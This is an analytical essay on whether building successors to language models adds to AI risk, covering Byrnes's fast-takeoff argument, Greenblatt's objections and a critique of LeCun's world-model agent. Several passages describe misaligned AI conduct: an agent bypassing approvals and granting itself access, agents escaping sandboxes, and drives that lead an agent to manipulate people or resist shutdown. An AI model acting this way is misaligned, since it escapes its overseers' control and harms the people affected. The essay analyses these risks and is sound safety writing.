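# Is inventing a new AI paradigm part of the safety problem or part of its solution?

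## Who is trying to replace large language models, and what do they say about safety?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. It first learns to predict human text, then learns in further training to follow instructions, reason and act. ChatGPT and its competitors run on LLMs. Several companies now want to replace LLMs with a different kind of AI. Two of these companies have raised more than a billion dollars each, and the best known of the founders promises that his replacement will be safe. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that inventing the next kind of AI is part of the problem, because it brings dangerous systems closer before anyone knows how to make them safe.

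### How a language model learns

Training begins with as much text as the developer can collect. A program cuts the text into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the token that came next had probability p, the penalty is −log p (the natural logarithm), which is about 0.7 for p = 0.5 and about 4.6 for p = 0.01. The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. After trillions of predictions, the network has learned grammar, many facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token.

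At this point the network can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. The rule that sets the score is called the reward function. Sometimes the score reflects what human raters prefer, and sometimes a program checks a sum or runs code that the model wrote. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, noted that recent gains had come in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where reinforcement learning works well because the right answers are clear in advance.

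After training ends and the developer releases the model, it can still read new documents and keep notes, but its numbers no longer change in ordinary use. Several of the founders described below want models whose numbers keep changing during use.

### Additions and replacements

In this debate, a paradigm is a basic way of building AI, defined by how the system learns and how it chooses its actions. Giving an LLM a search engine, a longer memory or more practice on programming tasks only adds to the existing paradigm, because the model still learned most of what it knows by imitating text and still acts by producing tokens. A system that learned everything by trial and error, or that chose each action by simulating the results, would be a new paradigm. Continual learning, meaning learning that carries on after release, is harder to classify. An LLM that kept adjusting its parameters as it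 worked would learn in a new way but would still start from imitating text, so one could reasonably call it either an addition or a new paradigm.

Many researchers doubt that the current paradigm will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can plan and carry out ambitious projects in most fields, as people can, though authors set the bar differently. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body, surveyed 475 AI researchers about this and published the results in March 2025. According to Brookings, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The AAAI report also lists what current models do badly, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. The new companies are trying to fix much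 the same weaknesses.

The survey explains why money and talent are going into alternatives, but it is weaker as evidence that LLMs will fall short, because it records opinions that are now more than a year and a half old. Its question was also about scaling, so a researcher who expected scaling plus two or three good additions to be enough could still have answered "unlikely".

### AMI Labs

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for his work on neural networks. He spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta and told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). A few weeks later he said, "There is a need for a paradigm change" (The Indian Express, *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated*). His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), was less than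 three months old when it announced on March 10, 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) lists Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia, Samsung and Singapore's Temasek among the investors. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the company's value at $3.5 billion before the investment.

AMI builds world models. A world model is the part of an AI that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Building one by training a network to predict the next frames of a video, much as an LLM predicts the next token, works badly because most of what a camera records is unpredictable. Nobody can say how each leaf on a tree will move, and a network penalized for every wrong pixel wastes capacity trying to predict such movements. In text that Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026) reproduces, AMI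 gives this as its reason for predicting in "abstract representations" that ignore such detail.

LeCun calls the design a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns a stretch of video into a list of numbers, its representation. A second network, the predictor, uses the representation of the part already seen to predict the representation of the part still hidden. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the encoder's representation of the hidden part. Because training compares representations rather than pixels, the encoder can drop details such as leaves and keep an approaching car. But it could also give every video the same representation, which would make the predictions perfect but useless, so the designers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

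To plan, the system also needs an imagined action as input. At a meeting in Seoul on October 12, 2026, LeCun described a system that takes the present state of the world and an action it might perform, and predicts the state that would follow (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). A planner can compare the predicted results of many actions and carry out the one that best fits its goal.

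The results so far are modest compared with the ambition. Observer's *Meta's Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's team produced at Meta, as a video encoder whose output can feed into a language model. Used that way, it adds to the current paradigm instead of replacing it. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's training target and showed that current models "stay brittle". LeCun does not claim that the problem is solved, and he told the Seoul audience that no robot can yet do what a 10-year-old does without any training.

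### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver was a key contributor to AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, the game-playing programs that made Google DeepMind famous. He left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first major funding). AI Directory, summarising Silver's interview with Wired, puts the valuation at $5.1 billion. The company's joint announcement with Google, PR Newswire's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026), confirms the $1.1 billion. By September Silver had hired six people as "cofounders". Four were former DeepMind colleagues, and three of those had worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the strategy game StarCraft II.

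Silver objects that LLMs start from human knowledge and so inherit its limits. In the Wired interview, he imagined sending a text-trained AI back to an age when most people thought the Earth was flat. It would repeat that belief because it would have no way to test it. He wants to build a "superlearner" that begins with no human text. Writing for Sequoia Capital, the venture firm that backs him, Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it would discover everything through its own experience, starting with basic motor skills. The stated goal is an "endlessly learning superintelligence", as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI that works things out far better and faster than people in essentially every field.

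The precedent is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, with the rules and no human games. In their paper on the "Era of Experience", Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities in other fields in this way, learning for months or years and using world models to foresee the results of their actions. Investors take the prediction seriously because of the record in games, but a board game has a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner. Medicine and engineering have neither, so somebody has to decide what the reward function will count as success.

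### Oak Lab and Core Automation

Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, has started a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* explains their reasoning. They think the world is vastly more complex than any agent or any simulator, so every agent works with approximations and has to keep correcting them. Sutton says LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

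The standard difficulty with such learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new overwrites what it learned before. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a small share of a network's least useful units so that the network can keep learning. The founders aim to build a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Sequoia Capital's summary of the conversation includes no funding figure or demonstration.

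Jerry Tworek played a key role in building OpenAI's reasoning models before he left to start Core Automation. According to The Decoder, he thinks continuous learning is one of the last missing pieces and that models that cannot learn from live data will hit a ceiling. The article gives no financial figures or results for the company. Core Automation might be building a new paradigm or a large addition to the existing one, and a one-line statement of its aim is not enough to tell which.

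### What the founders say about safety

Capabilities research makes AI able to do more, whatever the researchers' motive. Alignment is the technical problem of getting an AI to pursue what its designers intend. The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026) gives an example of alignment failing, in which a company tells an AI agent to maximise productivity and the agent bypasses approval processes and grants itself wider access because the restrictions hinder its goal. That agent may be extremely capable. A better world model would let it predict the consequences of its actions more accurately, but it would still need a reason to avoid the bad ones.

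LeCun's case for the safety of his approach starts with prediction. In Seoul, The Korea Times reports, he argued that nobody can rely on a system to behave properly or safely if it cannot predict the consequences of its actions. On its launch page, AMI promises systems that are "controllable and safe", and a company statement quoted by EDB Singapore, the country's economic development agency, describes planning "with an emphasis on safety and reliability". According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the Seoul meeting, LeCun said that goal-driven systems could check their plans against safety constraints before acting. He acknowledged that this would not be simple to build, and called it an engineering problem.

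He also thinks the danger is small to begin with. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI causing human extinction, a risk that hundreds of prominent people placed alongside pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement in 2023. The headline applies his phrase "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase refers only to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their limits, including the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable" and blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

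LeCun repeated the diagnosis in Seoul, where he spoke of flawed sandboxes and companies with too little expertise in security. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean report from the same day, writes that he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that AI with proper safety standards is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. He argued that progress will come gradually and in many fields, so no AI with superhuman powers can appear overnight. The danger he does take seriously is the political one of a handful of companies controlling the AI through which everyone gets information.

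Even if he is right about the sandboxes, his judgement is about LLM agents in 2026, and we can infer little from it about what AMI hopes to build, a machine that understands the physical world and plans in it. LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris in September that intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge, though not within three years. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), a report on that talk, concludes that if LLMs are too limited to be dangerous and only an AI superior to humans could do what the pessimists fear, then the world models LeCun intends to create are the ones to worry about.

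Silver and his backers talk mostly about what Ineffable's system could achieve. Huang and Lin describe the mission as making "first contact with superintelligence" and ask what it means to build a mind that is not a copy of our own. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, praised the company's potential to transform entire sectors when she announced an investment by the state fund Sovereign AI. Silver told Wired that he would give whatever he earns from his stake to charity, which is good evidence about his motives but not about what a superlearner would do. Neither Sequoia Capital's summary of the Oak Lab interview nor The Decoder's short account of Core Automation mentions safety.

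### Three kinds of work

All of this can be called work on safer AI, but the activities have very different effects. AMI Labs is building a more capable paradigm and claims that it will be safe. Ineffable, Oak Lab and Core Automation are also trying to build something more capable, but they say less about safety.

Others propose designing a new paradigm mainly to make the system safe, even if that makes it less capable. Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and LawZero, the non-profit of Turing laureate Yoshua Bengio, describe themselves in roughly these terms.

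Researchers can also study the safety of a future paradigm without building it. Byrnes does this for what he calls brain-like AGI, a future AI that would learn and plan by the principles of the human brain rather than by imitating text. He asks what goals such a system would develop under a given reward function, and how its designers might lose control of it. Doing this without helping to build the system is harder than it looks, because a good enough account of how a brain-like AI would learn is also a start on the instructions for building one.

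## Why would inventing the next paradigm add to the danger?

"Foom" is slang among AI safety researchers for a jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence within weeks or months. In the classic story, which the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did most to spread, a small team makes a breakthrough with very little computing power, the AI improves itself, and nobody outside has time to react. Most safety researchers now think the success of LLMs has made that story implausible. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends much of it, and concludes that the researchers who are trying to replace LLMs are making the situation worse. He does not number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

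1. LLMs will never become AGI, however much computing power, extra training and software developers add.
2. A simpler and far more efficient learning algorithm exists, because the human brain runs one, and sooner or later someone will find it.
3. Once an AI built on that algorithm does anything impressive, very little work separates it from superintelligence.
4. Nobody knows how to align an AI of this kind.
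5. People therefore have to prepare before the discovery, and every year before it is valuable.
6. So anyone who hastens the discovery adds to the risk.

### The premises and the numbers

Byrnes states the first premise without defending it. In 2025 no LLM could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, and he expects that none ever will. Groups of people do this, so some algorithm can, and he infers that LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm. He thought the answer would be clear "quite soon".

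For the second premise, Byrnes points to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and the parts that handle language look much like the rest. He takes this as a sign that the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns from experience. The design has to fit into the genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain invented science and rockets, which evolution had not prepared them for. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the six layers do. If one of these theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program with the abilities of a human cortex.

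Researchers measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ of them, mostly in 2022. Byrnes guesses that the new paradigm would reach human level with 1,000 times less, about 2 × 10²², and that something like one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, would be enough. In practice he expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and to finish in a couple of weeks. These guesses roughly agree, since an H100 performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second and ten of them would need about 23 days at full speed. One commenter under the essay put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, fifteen times Byrnes's figure, and priced it at about $200,000 in 2025, so a great many groups could afford either amount.

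Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Another commenter noted that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, so a network with one byte for each would need 100 terabytes, while a top gaming GPU holds 32 gigabytes. Even a network with a hundredth of the connections and two bits for each would need 250 gigabytes. Ten H100s could hold that smaller network, but the larger one would take more than a thousand. Byrnes's hardware figure therefore rests on the untested assumption that a program can do the brain's work with far less memory than the number of connections suggests.

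Byrnes's third premise is based on a difference in how the two kinds of AI learn. LLMs became useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like AI would start from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and for most of its development it would be worse than an LLM at anything people would pay for. Byrnes argues that by the time it could do something LLMs cannot, its developers would have nearly everything they needed for superintelligence. They could then add neurons, run it faster, make copies and merge what the copies had learned. He guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research separate "seemingly irrelevant" from superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built around LLMs, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. In calendar time he guesses 0 to 2 years, and at the low end a single training run would cross it.

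He thinks the discovery itself is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, which from 2025 means between 2030 and 2050. He offers this range as a guess and adds that nobody knows. To support the early date, he points out that the field went from having no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023.

Byrnes defends the fourth premise in a sequel, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He argues that unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough, this kind of AI will scheme and will pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether its own programmers live or die. He therefore wants work on alignment and on protocols for safe testing to begin while the new paradigm can still run only toy demonstrations.

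He expected the next paradigm to struggle to attract attention or earn much money until it did things that LLMs could not, but this has already proved wrong. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence raised billion-dollar rounds without any such result. Funding on that scale probably brings the discovery closer. It also makes the discovery less likely to happen unnoticed, although the decisive idea could still come from a researcher with little money.

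### How sudden would it be?

A much better algorithm could still be found, even though people already have a financial incentive to look for one. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but cites wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also notes that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unproved despite a $1 million prize. These examples show that a good idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but not that it will work well as soon as someone finds it.

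Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pressed this point in the comments, where the dispute is about takeoff, the passage from AI that seems unimportant to superintelligence. Greenblatt expects weak versions of a new paradigm to come first, and expects developers to combine them with LLMs, which would make the change more gradual. He thinks someone would use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big chunks of AI research, and that this would happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI.

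Greenblatt's 3% applies to only part of Byrnes's forecast, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt expects a takeoff of six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. He also gave a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. The two forecasts therefore overlap in length, and they differ much more over what people would see in the meantime. Greenblatt expects expensive systems doing valuable work, while Byrnes expects a niche project that few people have heard of.

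Byrnes replies that progress can be gradual only if some obstacle lets the AI do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He cannot think of one. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency. An early version might need 1,000 times more computation than a human lifetime to match top experts, and researchers would need time to close that gap. Byrnes expects them to close most of it in the toy phase, since nobody would wait through a year of training when a few months of work could shorten it. Once they understood the brain in outline, they could also draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the details.

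Byrnes and Greenblatt both cite Go as evidence. Between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best, which fits Byrnes's picture. Greenblatt replies that Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates that AlphaZero's skill rose by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human ability with each tenfold increase in computation. Going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to strongly superhuman play at 7.5 would then take 30 to 300 times more computation.

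He expects AI in general to gain only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computation at the point where it matches top humans. At that rate, the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take 5.5 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 4.6 factors of ten, or roughly 40,000 times more computation. A laboratory might find 30 times more chips in months, but it would have to get most of the increase from better algorithms. The speed of takeoff depends heavily on which rate applies to a brain-like AI, which can't be measured because no such AI exists.

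### How simple is the brain?

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the brain's algorithm could combine 20 separate innovations, since the genome has room for them, and that each must have been useful when it appeared because evolution works by small steps. Researchers who found only a few of them might then have a costly or mediocre AGI and need years to find the rest. Byrnes answers that an AI with only some of the parts would probably do nothing that LLMs can't already do, so nobody would call it impressive. Another reader added that engineers developed the steam engine through cruder machines, but someone copying a modern one part by part may not get it to work at all until the last part is in place.

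Greenblatt also thinks the brain looks far more complex than an LLM, even counting only the parts that learn. He says the core of an LLM would fit into a 30-page guide, and it still took many years of research to get from there to today's models. Byrnes replies that much of the brain's complexity has nothing to do with intelligence. Some of it specifies which muscles to contract to vomit, for example, and an engineer could leave that out. This is a fair answer about the size of the problem, but the cortex proves only that a powerful algorithm exists. Neuroscientists have looked for it for decades without success, which suggests that it is hard to find but is weak evidence about how much work would remain afterwards.

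Other readers doubted that the cortex holds what LLMs are missing. One who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain, thought that the cortex does roughly what an LLM's network does, and that LLMs lack the deeper parts. On that view, AGI would be an LLM with equivalents of those parts added.

Another commenter objected that there may be many possible successors to LLMs, some safer than others, and that designers might make a brain-like one altruistic in the way that some people are. The first objection matters most for the companies described earlier, because Byrnes derives both his low hardware figure and his fear of misalignment from the assumption that the next paradigm will be brain-like. Even if something very different from LLMs replaces them, Greenblatt does not think it will most likely be brain-like. Any other design would need a separate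 argument that it takes little hardware to train and is hard to align.

### What the history of LLMs suggests

During the exchange, Byrnes asked Greenblatt what had made LLMs more efficient. If it took thousands of person-years of small improvements, a new paradigm might need as much work, and that work would be Greenblatt's bottleneck. If researchers usually get close to the best achievable efficiency soon after they begin, a takeoff could be short. Byrnes returned to the question in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

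His main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested key innovations on small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. According to the group's summary, MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the gain over the last decade came from innovations that help more as training grows.

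The chief example is the Transformer, which replaced an older network design, the LSTM, in language models around 2018. Byrnes supposes that a Transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at the size of 2018's models and 10N times at the size of 2025's. A developer who switched in 2018 and then only made its models bigger would seem to have gained another factor of 10 from algorithms, even though the algorithm hadn't changed. Excluding the switch to Transformers, Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms brought less than a tenfold gain between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year.

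As a check, he uses nanochat, a small LLM that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold fall might come from a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from fitting the program to the machine and only 5 from learning algorithms. A brain-like AI would not depend on collected data the way LLMs do, so he thinks the factor of 8 from better data would not apply to it. Cheaper training would also let researchers test improvements faster.

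Byrnes calls this kind of analogy weak evidence and says he has no experience of training LLMs. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that he had omitted some of the biggest gains, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which lets a small model match a much larger one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, included such training and estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Part of that reduction may come from training small models on the output of larger ones, which would not be possible for the first AI of a new paradigm because no larger model of its kind would exist.

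The findings of Gundlach and colleagues also support Greenblatt's argument. If the most important innovations help mainly in large training runs, the owners of large clusters will probably see impressive results first. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained with about a tenth of the chip-hours used for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's most helpful innovations work best at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that such algorithms can support a plausible case for or against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. The history of LLMs does not settle how a different paradigm would develop.

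### A strong and a weak version

Byrnes's conclusion can hold even if his forecast of takeoff is wrong. In the strong version of the argument, takeoff is so sharp that superintelligence arrives before anyone has studied a similar system for long. Nearly all useful preparation must then come before the discovery, and hastening the discovery leaves less time for it. The weak version is only that safety research and institutions need time, and any acceleration leaves them less. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI took this position in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, writing that rising capabilities are the problem, whichever paradigm produces them.

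| Premise | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs will not reach AGI | Needed, or LLMs may create the danger first | Needed only in part: the new paradigm must bring dangerous AI sooner than LLMs would |
| A simple and very efficient algorithm exists | Needed, because it lets a small group go all the way | Any more capable paradigm is enough |
| Little work separates "impressive" from superintelligence | Needed | Not needed |
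| Nobody knows how to align it | Needed | Needed in a milder form: alignment is unfinished |
| Preparation before the discovery is useful | Needed, because little time remains afterwards | Needed, though people can also prepare afterwards |

Suppose the new paradigm is discovered 15 years from now. If dangerous systems follow one year later, the world has 16 years to prepare, but researchers have only one year to study a real system. If dangerous systems follow ten years later, the world has 25 years to prepare, including ten years of work on real systems, which are probably more useful than the years before them. Making the discovery a year sooner removes one year of preparation in either case, so the weak version of the argument is easier to defend. But under a slow takeoff the harm it describes may be small, because the world loses one year in 25 and still has the ten years of work on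 real systems.

The weak version also applies to far more people, including those who make LLMs more capable, since they may bring dangerous systems closer too. Only the strong version gives a special reason to blame the inventors of a new paradigm. Both versions depend on Byrnes's own condition that later is better "other things equal". A project that brought the discovery forward but made T longer, for instance by starting with a system that is easier to control, could leave more time in total.

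### Safety work that may not carry over

A new paradigm could also do harm by making existing safety work inapplicable, even if it arrived no sooner. Byrnes estimates that probably more than 95% of the people in AI alignment, safety and governance treat LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of their methods rely on features that a successor may lack. Researchers can read the text that an LLM writes while it reasons, but a system that plans inside a world model would not have to write any. Evaluators test a model before release and expect it to have the same abilities afterwards. Byrnes warns that an AI that kept learning might fail to understand something during the test but work it out later.

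People disagree about how much current safety work would survive a new paradigm. Greenblatt says most of his work makes no strong assumptions about the paradigm, except that developers can train the AI and that takeoff is relatively slow. Byrnes denies that takeoff would be slow, and if it is sharp, even methods that suit the new design could fail. Secure sandboxes and rules for testing seem less tied to LLMs, and Byrnes wants people to prepare them in advance.

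LLMs might also help whoever builds the successor. One commenter suggested giving a brain-like AI an LLM as a critic, which could judge whether a plan risked disempowering humanity and would interpret that question as people mean it. But the commenter acknowledged that an AI that keeps learning might learn to trick the critic. Developers could instead ask LLMs to redo the safety research for the new paradigm. People would still have to judge the results, and a method that looks convincing on LLMs can fail on a system that learns differently.

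Whether inventors deserve the blame for this loss depends on Byrnes's first premise, that LLMs cannot reach AGI. If the premise is true, another paradigm has to come before AGI, and much of the existing work will lose its value when it does. Inventors then affect only how much time people have to replace that work. If LLMs can reach AGI, the main argument is at its weakest, but this second route to harm is at its strongest, because a new paradigm would discard knowledge about LLMs that people could have kept using.

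One commenter, who had long worked in a cortex-modelling laboratory, leaned towards staying with LLMs because Byrnes predicts rapid progress for brain-like AI. The commenter thought that LLMs alone would stall, but that adding memory and clever prompting could take them to AGI, perhaps from a lower starting point and at a slower pace, which would leave more time to align them. The commenter didn't expect LLMs to be much easier to align. Their only real advantage for alignment, in the commenter's view, was that LLM agents still reasoned mostly in text that people could follow, and developers might give that up if it reduced performance too much.

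## Would the proposed designs be as controllable as their inventors say?

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that almost everyone he can think of who is looking for a paradigm more powerful than LLMs already describes the work in words that suggest safety. He lists "controllability", "robustness", "adaptability" and "interpretability", and gives an example of each. One example is a researcher he had challenged for using "controllability" to describe an attempt to get past the limits of LLMs. He thinks these people are generally sincere but mistaken, and that having fooled themselves, they will also fool their friends, colleagues and government regulators.

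### Four words with two meanings

Each of the words can describe a system that does its task reliably, a system that people can correct, or both.

| Word | Reliable performance | Correction by people |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | The system carries out the commands it receives | People can stop it or change its goal, even halfway through a task |
| Robustness | It keeps working in conditions it never met in training | It keeps accepting correction in such conditions |
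| Adaptability | It learns new tasks quickly | It drops a behaviour when people object |
| Interpretability | Engineers can see why it failed and repair it | Overseers can see what it is planning and step in |

Customers will pay for everything in the middle column. For simple machines, that column also covers most of safety, because a robot arm that drops fewer parts injures fewer people. For machines that plan, the columns can conflict. A delivery robot that finds a way around every obstacle is very robust, but those obstacles include a person reaching for its off switch. Interpretability can serve both purposes, because a tool that shows overseers what a system is planning also helps engineers improve its planning.

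Two of the proposals, LeCun's and Silver and Sutton's, are detailed enough to examine. Byrnes agrees with their inventors that AI of roughly this kind could become very powerful, but disagrees that it would be controllable.

### LeCun's architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a complete agent that includes a world model. Lecture slides from Temple University list the agent's six modules. Perception estimates the present state of the world, and the world model predicts possible future states. A cost module rates each state with a single number, which LeCun calls the agent's discomfort. The actor looks for the best sequence of actions. A short-term memory keeps track of present and predicted states, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task.

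The slides for an April talk by LeCun (2022) show how the agent plans. It starts from the current state s₀ and a proposed list of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … The world model computes s₁ = Pred(s₀, a₀), then s₂ = Pred(s₁, a₁), and so on through the list. The cost module computes C(s) for each state, and the actor changes the actions to reduce the total. Every part of the cost module is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in the state would change the cost. If the world model is differentiable too, the actor can improve a plan step by step instead of trying actions at random. Once the agent has found a good plan, it can train a faster module to produce the same actions without a search.

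The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost, which the designers fix permanently, measures immediate discomfort and works like a reward function with the sign reversed. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent and the violation of hard-coded constraints as examples of discomfort. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost might also include counterparts of pain, hunger and curiosity, as well as pleasure at seeing people happy. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost, so the agent can judge a plan without simulating everything that comes after it.

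LeCun has reasons for calling such an agent "controllable and steerable". Its designers specify its basic drives in one place, whereas an LLM has no separate component that contains its goals. Learning cannot alter these drives, a restriction LeCun insists on to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. The configurator can still change how much each drive counts. If the cost is u₁·IC₁(s) + u₂·IC₂(s) and so on, where each IC is one drive, raising u₂ makes the agent give more weight to the second drive. Designers could also add terms that make forbidden states very costly.

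This control over the score gives people control over the agent only if the score captures what they want. In lecture slides named after LeCun's paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Wollowski (2024) quotes LeCun's aim of machines driven by intrinsic objectives rather than "external supervision, or external rewards". An agent built this way would not take its goals from its supervisors, so people's control over it would depend entirely on what the designers wrote into the intrinsic cost.

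### What the drives would favour

Byrnes replied to LeCun in 2023 that several of the suggested drives would make an agent harder to control. Suppose a low battery counts as hunger. If the agent predicts that people might leave it uncharged, it can reduce the hunger it expects by sweet-talking them or, better still, by gaining the ability to recharge without permission. Pain has a similar effect because people might cause it, and so does curiosity because people might not provide enough novelty.

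Safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually be more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, has plenty of resources and keeps that goal unchanged. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

Designers could build the agent without hunger, pain or curiosity, but Byrnes doubts that this would be enough. An agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and a goal that people want it to have, such as designing a better solar cell, creates the same incentives. He also rejects the idea that treating the agent well would make it kind, because sociopaths feel hunger and pain too, and they may be pleasant to someone only while they benefit from it.

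LeCun had already argued against such fears in a magazine article he wrote with a colleague, saying that "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination", any more than horns do. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that clever machines will be ambitious by nature. But the agent with the low battery seeks control without any drive to dominate, only because control keeps its battery charged. How far it would go depends on how far ahead it plans and what it is able to do. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that plans only ten seconds ahead has nothing to gain from winning anyone's trust.

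### A score for human happiness

LeCun also wants drives that favour people. The agent should find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. He devotes a few phrases to this and gives no code, so Byrnes had to guess at a version and invited LeCun to supply a better one. In Byrnes's version, human raters watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

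- Is the robot interacting with people?
- Are people nearby feeling joy?
- Is the robot in human company?
- Is someone praising it?
- Is anyone in pain?

A weighted average combines the answers, with pain counting against the total. A neural network learns to predict this average for any frame, and the designers then freeze the network and put it into the intrinsic cost.

In one imagined scene, the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until, in their delirium, they thank it over and over for leaving the drips running. Byrnes rates this scene 10 each for interaction, joy, company and praise, and 0 for pain. With equal weights, and pain subtracted, the total is 40. An ordinary pleasant afternoon might rate 7, 6, 8 and 3 in the first four categories and 2 for the pain of a stubbed toe, for a total of 22.

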